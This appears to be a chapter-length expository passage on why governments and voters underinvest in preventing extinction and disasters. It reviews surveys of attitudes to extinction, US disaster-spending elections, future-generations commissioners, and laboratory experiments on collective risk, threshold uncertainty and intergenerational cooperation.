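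The rest were not necessarily making a mistake. Half of the British participants who had just read about humanity's long future still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths mattered more. Some of them may believe, as many philosophers do, that failing to create future people is much less bad than killing living ones. The last version of the question is also heavily loaded, since it asks participants to assume a world without war, crime or depression. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

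Whether voters think extinction is much worse than the death of 80 per cent of humanity matters most when a government is considering something like a refuge, and much less for vaccines or early detection. Voters who think the two are nearly as bad as each other have every reason to want both prevented. In the same survey, 78 per cent said extinction would be bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6 on a seven-point scale.

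### Where extinction ranks among other priorities

People can want human extinction prevented and still put other issues first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, and 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median respondent thought the world spends 2 per cent of its income on this and should spend 11 per cent. When another 251 Americans ranked extinction risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

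Survey respondents gave extinction low priority even though they thought it was a real possibility. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, which amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, and the median participant in a Chinese sample put it at 15 per cent. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent before preventing extinction deserved top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

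Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of helping people grasp the scale of extinction, and neither led them to give preventing it higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to deserve top priority. If only expected deaths mattered, the probability required for human extinction would be about 8,000 times lower. The exercise lowered the median probability required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants who did it gave extinction no more priority over areas such as healthcare and education than the others did. In a study of another 568 people, a 10- to 15-minute course on multiplying a disaster's probability by its size made no difference to priorities either.

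These priorities may be less settled than they look. The city experiment used a scale that set extinction directly against five current issues, and even the people who hadn't considered the city leaned slightly towards extinction prevention. That is hard to reconcile with its sixth place out of eight. An official who read these results would learn that the public likes the idea of preventing extinction, but little about whether voters would accept a smaller hospital budget to pay for it.

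### What American voters rewarded

Elections give better evidence of what voters reward, because real money and offices are at stake. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes for more than 3,000 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself at different elections, after allowing for nationwide swings. When a county received more disaster relief, the president's party did better there. When a county received more money to prepare for disasters, such as for flood defences, they detected no gain for the party.

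Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. They estimated its value as follows.

1. When preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was 1 per cent higher, disaster damage in the next cycle was 0.105 per cent lower.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this came to $49.4 million of damage avoided.
3. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.
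4. Defences go on working in later cycles, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less today. With 6 per cent annual wear and 4 per cent interest, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the one before, and the total comes to about $15.

People often repeat the $15 figure without its margin of error. Judging by the reported standard error, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably do less good if governments had already funded the most urgent ones. Even at the low end of the range, the saving would exceed the money spent. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

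Presidents have an electoral reason to make that choice. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief, so a president who spent $100 million on relief could gain about 3,700 votes. Spending the same money on flood defences would eventually prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but win no votes. A four-year term makes this worse, because the flood that tests the defences may come under a successor, and if they hold, there is no disaster to prompt voters' gratitude. Some presidents will build the defences anyway, but they do so at an electoral disadvantage.

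Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that the whole community shared, such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether people would vote for a party that paid them to strengthen their own roofs. The study found little evidence that voters fail to reward preparedness because they are too impatient to value later benefits or because they credit those benefits to the wrong president. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one term, and they rewarded relief from the year before an election about as much as relief spread over three years.

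This is bad news for protection against extinction, which is a public good and can't be handed out as cheques. After a flood, voters can also punish a president who neglected the levees, but an extinction would leave no voters. Voters can learn only from smaller disasters, and the lesson may not last. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for their own state's flood defences, which experts had warned about before the storm. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large fall.

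### Do voters dislike prevention or just not hear about it?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that political scientists have misread the election results, because votes don't show what people would want if they knew where the money went. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would prioritise prevention over relief and 20 per cent the reverse. Even most Trump voters and most people who distrust the government favoured prevention. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only slightly, and a follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, found much the same priorities.

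Each participant also rated hypothetical governors who were running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, some had done so to pay for relief, and others had left spending unchanged. Extra spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. It raised the share of participants who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

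A hypothetical tax rise costs a survey participant nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on the ballot at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster. The results suggest that voters will pay for prevention when asked directly, but they can't show that voters prefer it to relief.

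Other surveys have had similar results. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between the two, and the median person gave 48 per cent to preparedness. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), a summary of their research, opponents tended to be uninformed or mistaken about the advantages of preparing. Having lived through a disaster made little difference.

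The elections and the surveys are compatible if most voters never hear about preparedness spending. Television crews film helicopters delivering supplies but rarely the inspection of a drainage channel. Politicians may also say little about this spending because they misjudge what the public wants. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee, and voters who don't know about the levee can't reward the legislator for it.

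The incentive that Healy and Malhotra describe is real, but publicity might correct it without a change in what voters want. One American programme offers tentative evidence. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness work that involved local businesses and community leaders, so residents were more likely to notice it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote shifted 1.9 per cent more in the party's favour in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this. Publicity may also be less effective for unfamiliar dangers than for floods, which most people can already picture.

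### Underestimating other people

Voters also misjudge one another. The best evidence concerns climate change, which also requires people to pay for a benefit they share with strangers and later generations. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries that hold 92 per cent of the world's population. Interviewers telephoned people in rich countries and met them in person in poorer ones, according to the University of Bonn's *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024).

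In one survey, 69 per cent of people said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted more political action. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of others in their country would agree to contribute, and Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country. Andre and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view that they wrongly believe most others reject.

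Such a mistake can stop conditional cooperators from cooperating at all. In the earlier coordination game, each country gained 2 if both acted and lost 3 if it acted alone, so acting made sense only if a country was more than 60 per cent confident that the other would act. Suppose players are paired at random in a population where 69 per cent are willing to act. A player who acts gains 2 × 0.69 − 3 × 0.31, or 0.45, on average. But a willing player who believes the figure is 43 per cent expects to lose 0.85 by acting, and so does nothing. If everyone believes this, nobody acts, and each person takes the others' inaction as proof that the belief was right.

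Correcting the belief is far easier than changing people's values, which makes this one of the more hopeful findings about collective action. But the 69 per cent only said they would pay. If many of them wouldn't, the guess of 43 per cent could be close to the share who actually would. Willingness to pay for the climate also doesn't show how many people would pay to guard against an engineered pandemic.

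A person might also hold back for fear of looking foolish or disloyal, especially if their neighbours would share the sacrifice. Inoue, Mifune and Saijo (2023) expected to find this in *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations*. They asked Japanese adults to imagine belonging to a two-person group whose leader could take 2,400 yen for the group, or take 1,800 yen and leave more for later groups, and would then divide the money. But participants who didn't yet know how the leader would divide it rated the leader's character 5.29 on average for leaving more to later groups and 4.45 for taking the larger sum, even though the generous choice came partly at their own expense.

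The advantage was much smaller once participants knew how the leader had split the money. The choice about later groups then changed the leader's rating by at most about a quarter of a point, while keeping the larger share lowered it by about a point. The sums were also small and imaginary. Inoue and colleagues offer some evidence that concern for later generations needn't hurt a politician, but voters will probably care more about whether the politician shares the burden fairly among people alive now.

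### Officials who speak for future people

People who haven't been born can't vote, so a few governments have created offices to speak for them. Wales has the best-known one. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a commissioner advises them and can review how well they do it. A body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations has to give its reasons, but the commissioner can't overrule or fine it.

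The clearest case of possible influence is a planned motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that it was incompatible with the Act, and the Welsh First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost as well as the damage to the environment, so it is hard to say how much difference she made. Her successor, Derek Walker, began a seven-year term in March 2023.

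Hungary went further in 2008, when its parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as commissioner for future generations, with powers to investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call for a halt to activities that harmed the environment. In 2012 a new constitutional order abolished the separate office. A deputy to the general human rights commissioner took over the work, but had to go through the commissioner to use the strongest powers. The constitution may have mattered more than the official. It obliges the state to preserve natural resources for future generations, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that duty when it struck down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit.

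At the global level, governments have only promised to consider the interests of people not yet born. United Nations member states made this promise in the Declaration on Future Generations, which they adopted in September 2024. It isn't legally binding, and states face no penalty for ignoring it. The General Assembly plans to review progress in the session that opens in September 2028, so in 2026 it is too early to credit the declaration with changing what governments do.

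None of these arrangements gives anyone control of a budget or a veto over a dangerous project, and the Welsh and Hungarian offices have worked mainly on planning and the environment. Legislatures have a reason to keep such offices weak, because an official with real power who gave future people the same weight as the living could demand almost unlimited sacrifices from the living, who can vote the legislature out. The Hungarian case also shows that a parliament can take back the independence it grants.

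## Cooperation to avoid a threshold nobody can locate

In the earlier coordination game, both countries knew that two safety measures would prevent the catastrophe. But governments facing a real danger rarely know how much effort is enough. Researchers have studied how much this uncertainty matters by having groups of people play games for real money. Most of these games are about climate change, but the players face a more general problem, since they must together give up enough to avoid a loss that would hit them all.

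### Milinski's game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it, and they knew from the start whether the chance was 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

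Each player's equal share of the target was €20. The table compares what players could expect to take home if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average payout if everyone pays €20 | Average payout if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

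The failures in the first two rows are weak evidence about people's ability to cooperate. At 10 per cent, reaching the target would have made the players poorer on average, and at 50 per cent they had nothing to gain from it. The target was clearly worth reaching only at 90 per cent, where half of the groups still missed it, mostly by a small margin. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) points out that a near miss is the worst possible result. A player who has paid €19 into a fund that falls short can expect to keep €2.10, compared with €4 for a player whose group never tried.

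Later groups did much better under similar rules. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 90 per cent version with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, and all 24 groups reached the target. So did another 26 groups whose members started with between €20 and €60, although the poorest players gave about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. Two more recent experiments, described below, made the loss certain but let players keep a tenth of their savings. When the target was known, 15 of 17 groups reached it in one experiment and 9 of 10 in the other.

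It isn't clear why the original groups did worse. They started slowly and had to catch up in the last rounds, whereas the Barcelona groups paid more than their share early and less once they were safe. But the Barcelona players were also more varied, aged 11 to 73, and knew that their money would fund tree planting nearby. Together, the results suggest that most small groups of strangers will cooperate if they know the target and expect to lose nearly everything by missing it.

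Players may start slowly as a strategy, not just out of carelessness. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated a population of players in which the more profitable strategies spread. When the risk was high, the dominant strategy came to be contributing nothing in the first half of the game and a full share in the second. This works because players know how many rounds remain and how much they still need. When they made the target vary at random, the success rate fell from 95 to 80 per cent, and with more variation it fell to 50 per cent.

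### Hiding the threshold

Real people reacted much more strongly than the simulated ones. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell below a threshold, every player lost €15.

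For half of the groups, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. For the others, any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold after everyone had contributed. Within each half, some groups knew that the loss would be €15, while others were unsure of its size. This made four treatments of ten groups each.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe, compared with none of the 20 that didn't know it. Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm, since all ten groups that knew only the threshold avoided the catastrophe, as did eight of the ten that knew both the threshold and the loss.

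The players had a chance to coordinate before they paid. Each proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, and everybody saw the proposals and pledges, though none were binding. The next table shows the averages for the groups that knew the size of the loss.

| | Threshold exactly 150 | Threshold from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed total for the group | 152 chips | 166 chips |
| Pledge per player | 14.7 chips | 15.8 chips |
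| Contribution per player | 15.1 chips | 7.7 chips |
| Players who gave at least what they had pledged | 98% | 18% |

Players who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than those who did, then gave half as much. Of the 100 players in the right-hand column, 32 pledged all 20 of their chips, but only two contributed that many. Their proposals were also too low to make the group safe, since removing the risk would have taken 200 chips. In a questionnaire afterwards, most players with a known threshold said they had used their pledges to signal what they would give, while most of those facing a wide range said they had used them to get others to give more.

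### Why an unknown threshold brings back free riding

The players in both columns faced the same €15 loss, but a single player's contribution mattered much less when the threshold was unknown.

In the first case, the threshold is known. If the other nine players give 15 chips each, for a total of 135, the tenth player has to decide whether to give 15 chips or none.

1. Fifteen chips cost €6, made up of €1 for the ten cheap ones and €5 for five expensive ones.
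2. If the player gives nothing, the pool stays at 135 and everyone loses €15.
3. The player also misses out on five cents for each of the 15 missing chips, which comes to €0.75.

Free riding therefore saves a player €6 but costs €15.75. A player who expects the others to contribute is better off contributing too, so this is a coordination game. The group can still end up with nobody giving, because one player with 20 chips can't reach 150 alone, but pledges can help the group avoid this.

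Now let the threshold lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and imagine that the pool already holds somewhere between those numbers.

1. One more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.
2. One per cent of €15 is €0.15, so the chip is worth that much to each player in added safety.
3. With the usual five cents, each player gains €0.20.
4. The ten players together gain €2, but the buyer of an expensive chip pays €1 for it.

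This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because the group does best if players contribute all of these chips, but a selfish player would contribute none. If all ten players gave everything, each would finish with €10, but a player who kept the ten expensive chips while the others gave everything would finish with €18. If all of them kept their expensive chips, the pool would hold at most 100 cheap ones, which is the bottom of the range, and catastrophe would be certain. Selfish players would then keep their cheap chips too, because below 100 a chip adds no safety and returns only five cents to a player who gives up ten. They would all give nothing and lose €4 each, although all of them would prefer the €10.

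The real players gave more than that, but not enough to protect themselves. The most common contribution was the ten cheap chips, and the average group collected 77. One group reached 107, which gave it a 7 per cent chance of survival.

### How much uncertainty is too much

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip in that range lowers the risk by 1/R. A selfish player will buy an expensive one if

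15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

This holds when R is no more than about 15.8. In a narrower range, staying safe is a coordination game, and in a wider one it is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to two treatments from the earlier study. The average threshold was always 150.

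| Threshold | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Average pledge | Average contribution | Gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups contributed enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of reaching it. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. The best of them collected 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Pledges hardly differed between the two treatments, so nobody could have predicted from the pledges alone which groups would fail.

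The experiment supports the model well, though each treatment had only ten groups of German students, and each group played for real only once. People also seem to cooperate somewhat more than selfish players would, since the students gave well above zero even when the range of possible thresholds was widest. But when safety requires nearly everyone to contribute in full, moderate contributions don't make the group partly safe.

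The 15.8-chip range is specific to this game. In general, the widest range of possible thresholds at which selfish players can still cooperate is the loss each would suffer divided by the net cost of one more unit of safety. Groups can therefore tolerate more uncertainty when the loss is larger or safety costs less. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, buying expensive chips would have been worthwhile even if the threshold could have been anywhere from 100 to 200.

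### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a threshold gets closer, for example by noticing that a climate system is recovering more slowly from disturbances. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such warnings would come in time. In the experiment, 240 people at an Australian university played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Each player had $40 to use over ten rounds and lost 90 per cent of whatever remained if the group fell short of the threshold. Players exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

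Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest began knowing only that it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower. The table shows the average result for ten groups of each kind and the total a perfectly cooperative group would have paid.

| What players knew about the threshold | Best total for the group | Actual total | Chance of avoiding the loss |
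|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $107 | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $132 | $124 | 61% |

The groups in the second row cooperated almost as well as they could, so their result is not another collapse of cooperation, though they could still expect to lose more than half of the time. The threshold might have been as high as $240, so complete safety would have cost the players everything they had. Even a perfectly cooperative group would have stopped at about $107 and accepted a 44 per cent chance of survival. Selfish players would have paid only about $11 between them.

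Groups that received a warning could afford complete safety. Those told that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 didn't take the opportunity, and gave little more than groups that had received no warning. Groups with the more precise warning gave clearly more in the last five rounds. Their chance of survival was also higher, at 61 per cent compared with 42, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Only two of these ten groups reached the $132 needed for complete safety, although the average group was less than $8 short, or about $1.30 per player.

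Hurlstone and colleagues note that uncertainty did less damage in their game than in Barrett and Dannenberg's, where it cut the chance of survival to almost nothing. One possible reason is that Hurlstone's players could watch and respond to each other's behaviour over ten rounds. The different threshold ranges may matter just as much. When a threshold can lie anywhere from zero upwards, even the first dollar contributed lowers the risk of catastrophe, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range the first 100 chips did not lower it at all.

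The two experiments together also show why no fixed level of precision will be enough for every danger. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that groups may need to know a threshold to within 10 to 30 per cent. Yet Barrett and Dannenberg's groups all failed when they knew that the threshold lay between 140 and 160, which is within 7 per cent of the midpoint. The precision people need depends on what they stand to lose and what they must give up to be safe. A warning must also come early enough to act on, but the surest way to locate a threshold is to get dangerously close to it.

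### What communication can fix

When the target is known, even very limited communication helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), 351 Chinese students played a ten-round game with a 50 per cent chance of loss. Between rounds, some groups could answer up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to succeed and whether they were satisfied with the others' contributions.

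| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Groups without communication tended to give up once they fell behind. Groups that could communicate kept contributing, and even those that failed usually came close. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in northern China and among volunteers from 33 countries. The benefit of communication for the largest groups is uncertain, because there were only eight groups with it and eight without, and the difference between 10 and 20 per cent amounts to about one group. The decline with group size is also discouraging for negotiations among nearly 200 governments.

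Communication can also help groups overcome an unfair start. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues review, a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players then made their own choices, those who had paid nothing, and so were richer, kept paying less. But groups avoided the loss far more often if players could announce what they intended to give, because the richer players offered to make up for their advantage and the poorer ones trusted them.

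The students who faced a threshold between 100 and 200 could also make proposals and pledges, but all of their groups failed. Communication helps when people would contribute if they knew that others would, as in a coordination game. Here, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer whatever anyone pledges. Pledges might still sway conditional cooperators, who care about more than the money, but those who have seen others break promises in earlier rounds or treaties have good reason to ignore new ones.

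### From poker chips to extinction

Nobody knows how many precautions would prevent an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and perhaps no amount would make either impossible. Even for climate change, where scientists have evidence from the distant past, the range is wide. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research suggesting that the polar ice sheets once tipped at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The students knew the limits of their range and that every number in it was equally likely, whereas governments have to guess both. It is unclear how much worse this makes things. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found worse results when players didn't know the odds, while others found no significant effect.

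The size of the loss, however, gives countries a stronger reason to act than the students had. Relative to the price of a precaution, extinction would be a far greater loss to each country than €15 was to a student deciding whether to buy a €1 chip. A rich country of 320 million people would gain by paying for the whole $50 billion programme described earlier, even though it can't tell whether the programme will make the difference between survival and disaster. But a country of 8 million would lose by paying for it alone, so it is in the same position as the student.

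An unknown threshold should therefore discourage small countries and individual firms much more than large countries. But this depends on how effective the precaution is. If the programme lowered the risk by only a tenth as much, it would be worth $32 billion to the large country, which would not pay for it alone either. Laboratory experiments can't test how people behave with stakes like these, and the game's clean collapse at 15.8 chips doesn't mean governments will fail in the same way.

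Players also had chances to learn from failure, which an extinction would not give humanity. Barrett and Dannenberg's students played five practice rounds, each with different partners, before the one that counted. Commenting on Milinski's game, the Harvard researcher Anna Dreber told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn from playing again and get better at reaching the target. Governments can practise on smaller dangers, such as ordinary epidemics, but only if they treat them as practice for something worse. The players in all of these games also risked losing their own money within the hour, whereas in games across generations the loss falls on whoever plays next.

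Another difference is that humanity faces several existential risks at once. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who expect to die out anyway invest less in the future. Luo, de Boer and colleagues tested a related idea on a small scale with 312 people in Bonn (*Cooperative climate action under background risk*, 2025). Their version of Milinski's game had a known target and a 90 per cent loss for missing it. In two of the three treatments, players also faced a 20 per cent chance of losing everything whether or not they reached the target, and in one of those two a larger payout compensated them for this risk.

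The extra danger did not make groups less likely to succeed. Fifteen of 17 groups reached the target without it, 15 of 17 with it, and 17 of 18 with both the danger and the compensation. Players who faced the extra danger even gave more in the first round. This is mildly encouraging, but the test was easy. A 20 per cent chance of losing everything cuts the average payout by a fifth whether or not the group succeeds, so contributing remains just as good a bet. The contributions also bought real carbon permits, which may have given people another reason to pay. Luo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where the loss is smaller or the temptation to free ride is stronger, and an unknown threshold strengthens that temptation.

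Governments also have years to negotiate. They can use that time to watch what others do and build trust, as players in the ten-round games could, but they can also use it to wait, as the winning strategy in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations did. Waiting fails if the threshold turns out to be higher than expected or the last round comes early. More usefully, governments can change the payoffs, which the students couldn't do. Because an uncertain danger is a weak deterrent, Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries need to impose penalties themselves, as they did with trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In their game, a fine of just over €0.80 for each expensive chip withheld would have been enough. With a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, contributing the chip would then have cost a selfish player less than withholding it, provided that the others had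 contributed and somebody could collect the fine.

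## Experiments on restraint for the sake of later generations

In the threshold games, players who gave too little risked losing their own money. But some precautions, such as refuges, mostly benefit people who come later, which removes most of the usual reasons to cooperate. Future people can't return a favour, bargain, or punish a generation that left them nothing. A generation that holds back also can't ensure that the next one will. Researchers have designed games with this structure to see how many people will hold back anyway, and which rules make their restraint actually benefit later generations.

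### The intergenerational goods game

For *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of five. Each group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the group took 50 or fewer, but if it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, another followed with 80 per cent probability, so a game lasted five groups on average.

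If every group takes 50 units, the groups will collect an average of 250 in total, compared with 100 if the first group empties the pool. But a selfish player should take 20 units whatever the other four do. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing from the others' restraint, because all of the benefit goes to later groups.

Even so, 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet the second group received a full pool in only four of the 18 games that continued. A full pool reached a third group in two games and never reached a fourth.

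In another version, each member proposed an amount to take, and everyone in the group then took the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. A standard economic model would not have predicted this. Median voting makes selfish people cooperate in an ordinary public goods game, where each gains if everybody has to contribute, but a selfish player in this game would vote to take 20.

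### Why voting worked

A rough calculation shows how a group can fail even when most of its members are willing to cooperate. Suppose that each of the five members cooperates with the same probability, independently of the others. Those who cooperate take or propose exactly 10 units, and the rest take or propose 20. Without a vote, all five have to cooperate because a single uncooperative member ruins the pool, but three are enough if the group votes.

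| Chance that each person cooperates | All five cooperate | At least three cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

This is a simplification, because some real players took less than their share and made up for others who took more. For example, a group stays within the limit if one person takes 14 units and the other four take 9 each. In the experiment, 20 per cent of first groups saved the pool without a vote, slightly more than the 15 per cent in the table.

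Voting also changed what people chose, raising the share who cooperated from 68 to 88 per cent (second row). Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured conditional cooperators, who no longer had to worry that they would give up money while someone else emptied the pool.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, later tried to separate the effect of the median rule from the effect of voting on people's choices. They used a similar game with a limit of 40 units and formed new groups by repeatedly drawing real players' decisions at random. When people chose freely, 19 per cent of pools refilled. Applying the median rule to those same choices raised this to 33 per cent, and using the choices of people who had actually voted raised it to 90 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from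 people choosing differently when they voted.

The majority rule alone had less effect here because only 52 per cent of the people who chose freely cooperated, which was too small a majority to restrain the selfish minority.

### When the vote binds only some people

Hauser and colleagues also tested a vote that bound only three of the five players. The other two didn't learn the result and could take what they liked.

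| Rule | First groups that left a full pool | All groups that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses freely | 20% | 6% |
| The vote binds three of the five | 70% | 32% |
| The vote binds all five | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column counts a group as a failure if it inherited an empty pool. At first, the partial vote worked much better than no vote, but the failures accumulated. To see what would happen in longer games, the researchers simulated 10,000 pools using the real players' decisions. After 15 generations, 1.5 per cent of the pools survived under the partial vote and 84 per cent under the full one.

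Those results correspond to survival rates of about 76 and 99 per cent per generation. A rule that works three times out of four in each generation will almost certainly fail within fifteen. Protection against extinction also has to work in every generation, because a single failure is permanent.

Full voting also worked fairly well when restraint required a larger sacrifice. When groups had to limit themselves to 30 units, or six each, to leave the next generation a full pool, 71 per cent still did so.

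### Punishment within a generation

A binding vote needs somebody to enforce it. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested a substitute that players could carry out themselves, which was punishing one another. They ran 35 sessions with 420 students at two German universities. In each session, up to four groups of three played one after another. Each member of the first group received €10, and if the group gave up at least €15 in total, the next group received the same money and the same choice. Members of the fourth group made no decision and received €5 each if the third group had given up enough.

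In about half the sessions, players could see what the other members of their group had given and pay €1 to take €3 from any of them, up to twice per person.

| Group | Received money without punishment | Received money with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 29% | 56% |
| Third | 12% | 28% |
| Fourth | 0% | 17% |

Without punishment, 68 per cent of players gave at least their €5 share, the same proportion as in the online game, compared with 79 per cent with punishment. That difference could be due to chance, but a small change in individual behaviour can matter a lot when everyone has to cooperate. If all three members must give €5, the chance of success is 31 per cent at the lower rate and 49 per cent at the higher one, not far from the results for the second group.

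Punishment could in principle have been a much stronger deterrent. A player who gave nothing saved €5, and two companions could take €6 from that player by spending €1 each. But a selfish companion has no reason to spend the euro, because punishing someone is itself a contribution to the public good. In groups that fell short, fines averaged only about €1.50 per member. Punishers seemed to have the right motive, since more than 90 per cent of them said they were being fair to later groups. Even so, the fees and fines used up most of what the later groups gained, and average earnings were not significantly higher than without punishment.

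### Delayed rewards

*Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) varied both when the benefit of holding back arrived and who received it. Neither of the two earlier games shows which of these makes people hold back less. Jacquet describes the study in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*. Groups of six had the same €40 per player and €120 target as in Milinski's game. If they reached the target, players in some groups would receive another €45 each the next day, and players in others would receive it seven weeks later. In a third version, the researchers would instead spend the money on planting oak trees, whose climate benefits would come decades later and go mostly to other people.

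According to a report in Time, groups became less likely to reach the target as the reward moved further into the future, and none of the groups playing for oak trees reached it. Many members of those groups had contributed at first.

The seven-week delay reduced cooperation less than the switch to trees did, which suggests that waiting was not the main problem. In the first two versions, a player who contributed an equal share of €20 could secure €45, so cooperating was profitable if the others did too. In the third, the player gave up €20 and got nothing back personally. However, the trees' benefit also came much later and was spread over many strangers, and players may have doubted whether a few oaks would make any difference. The experiment can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

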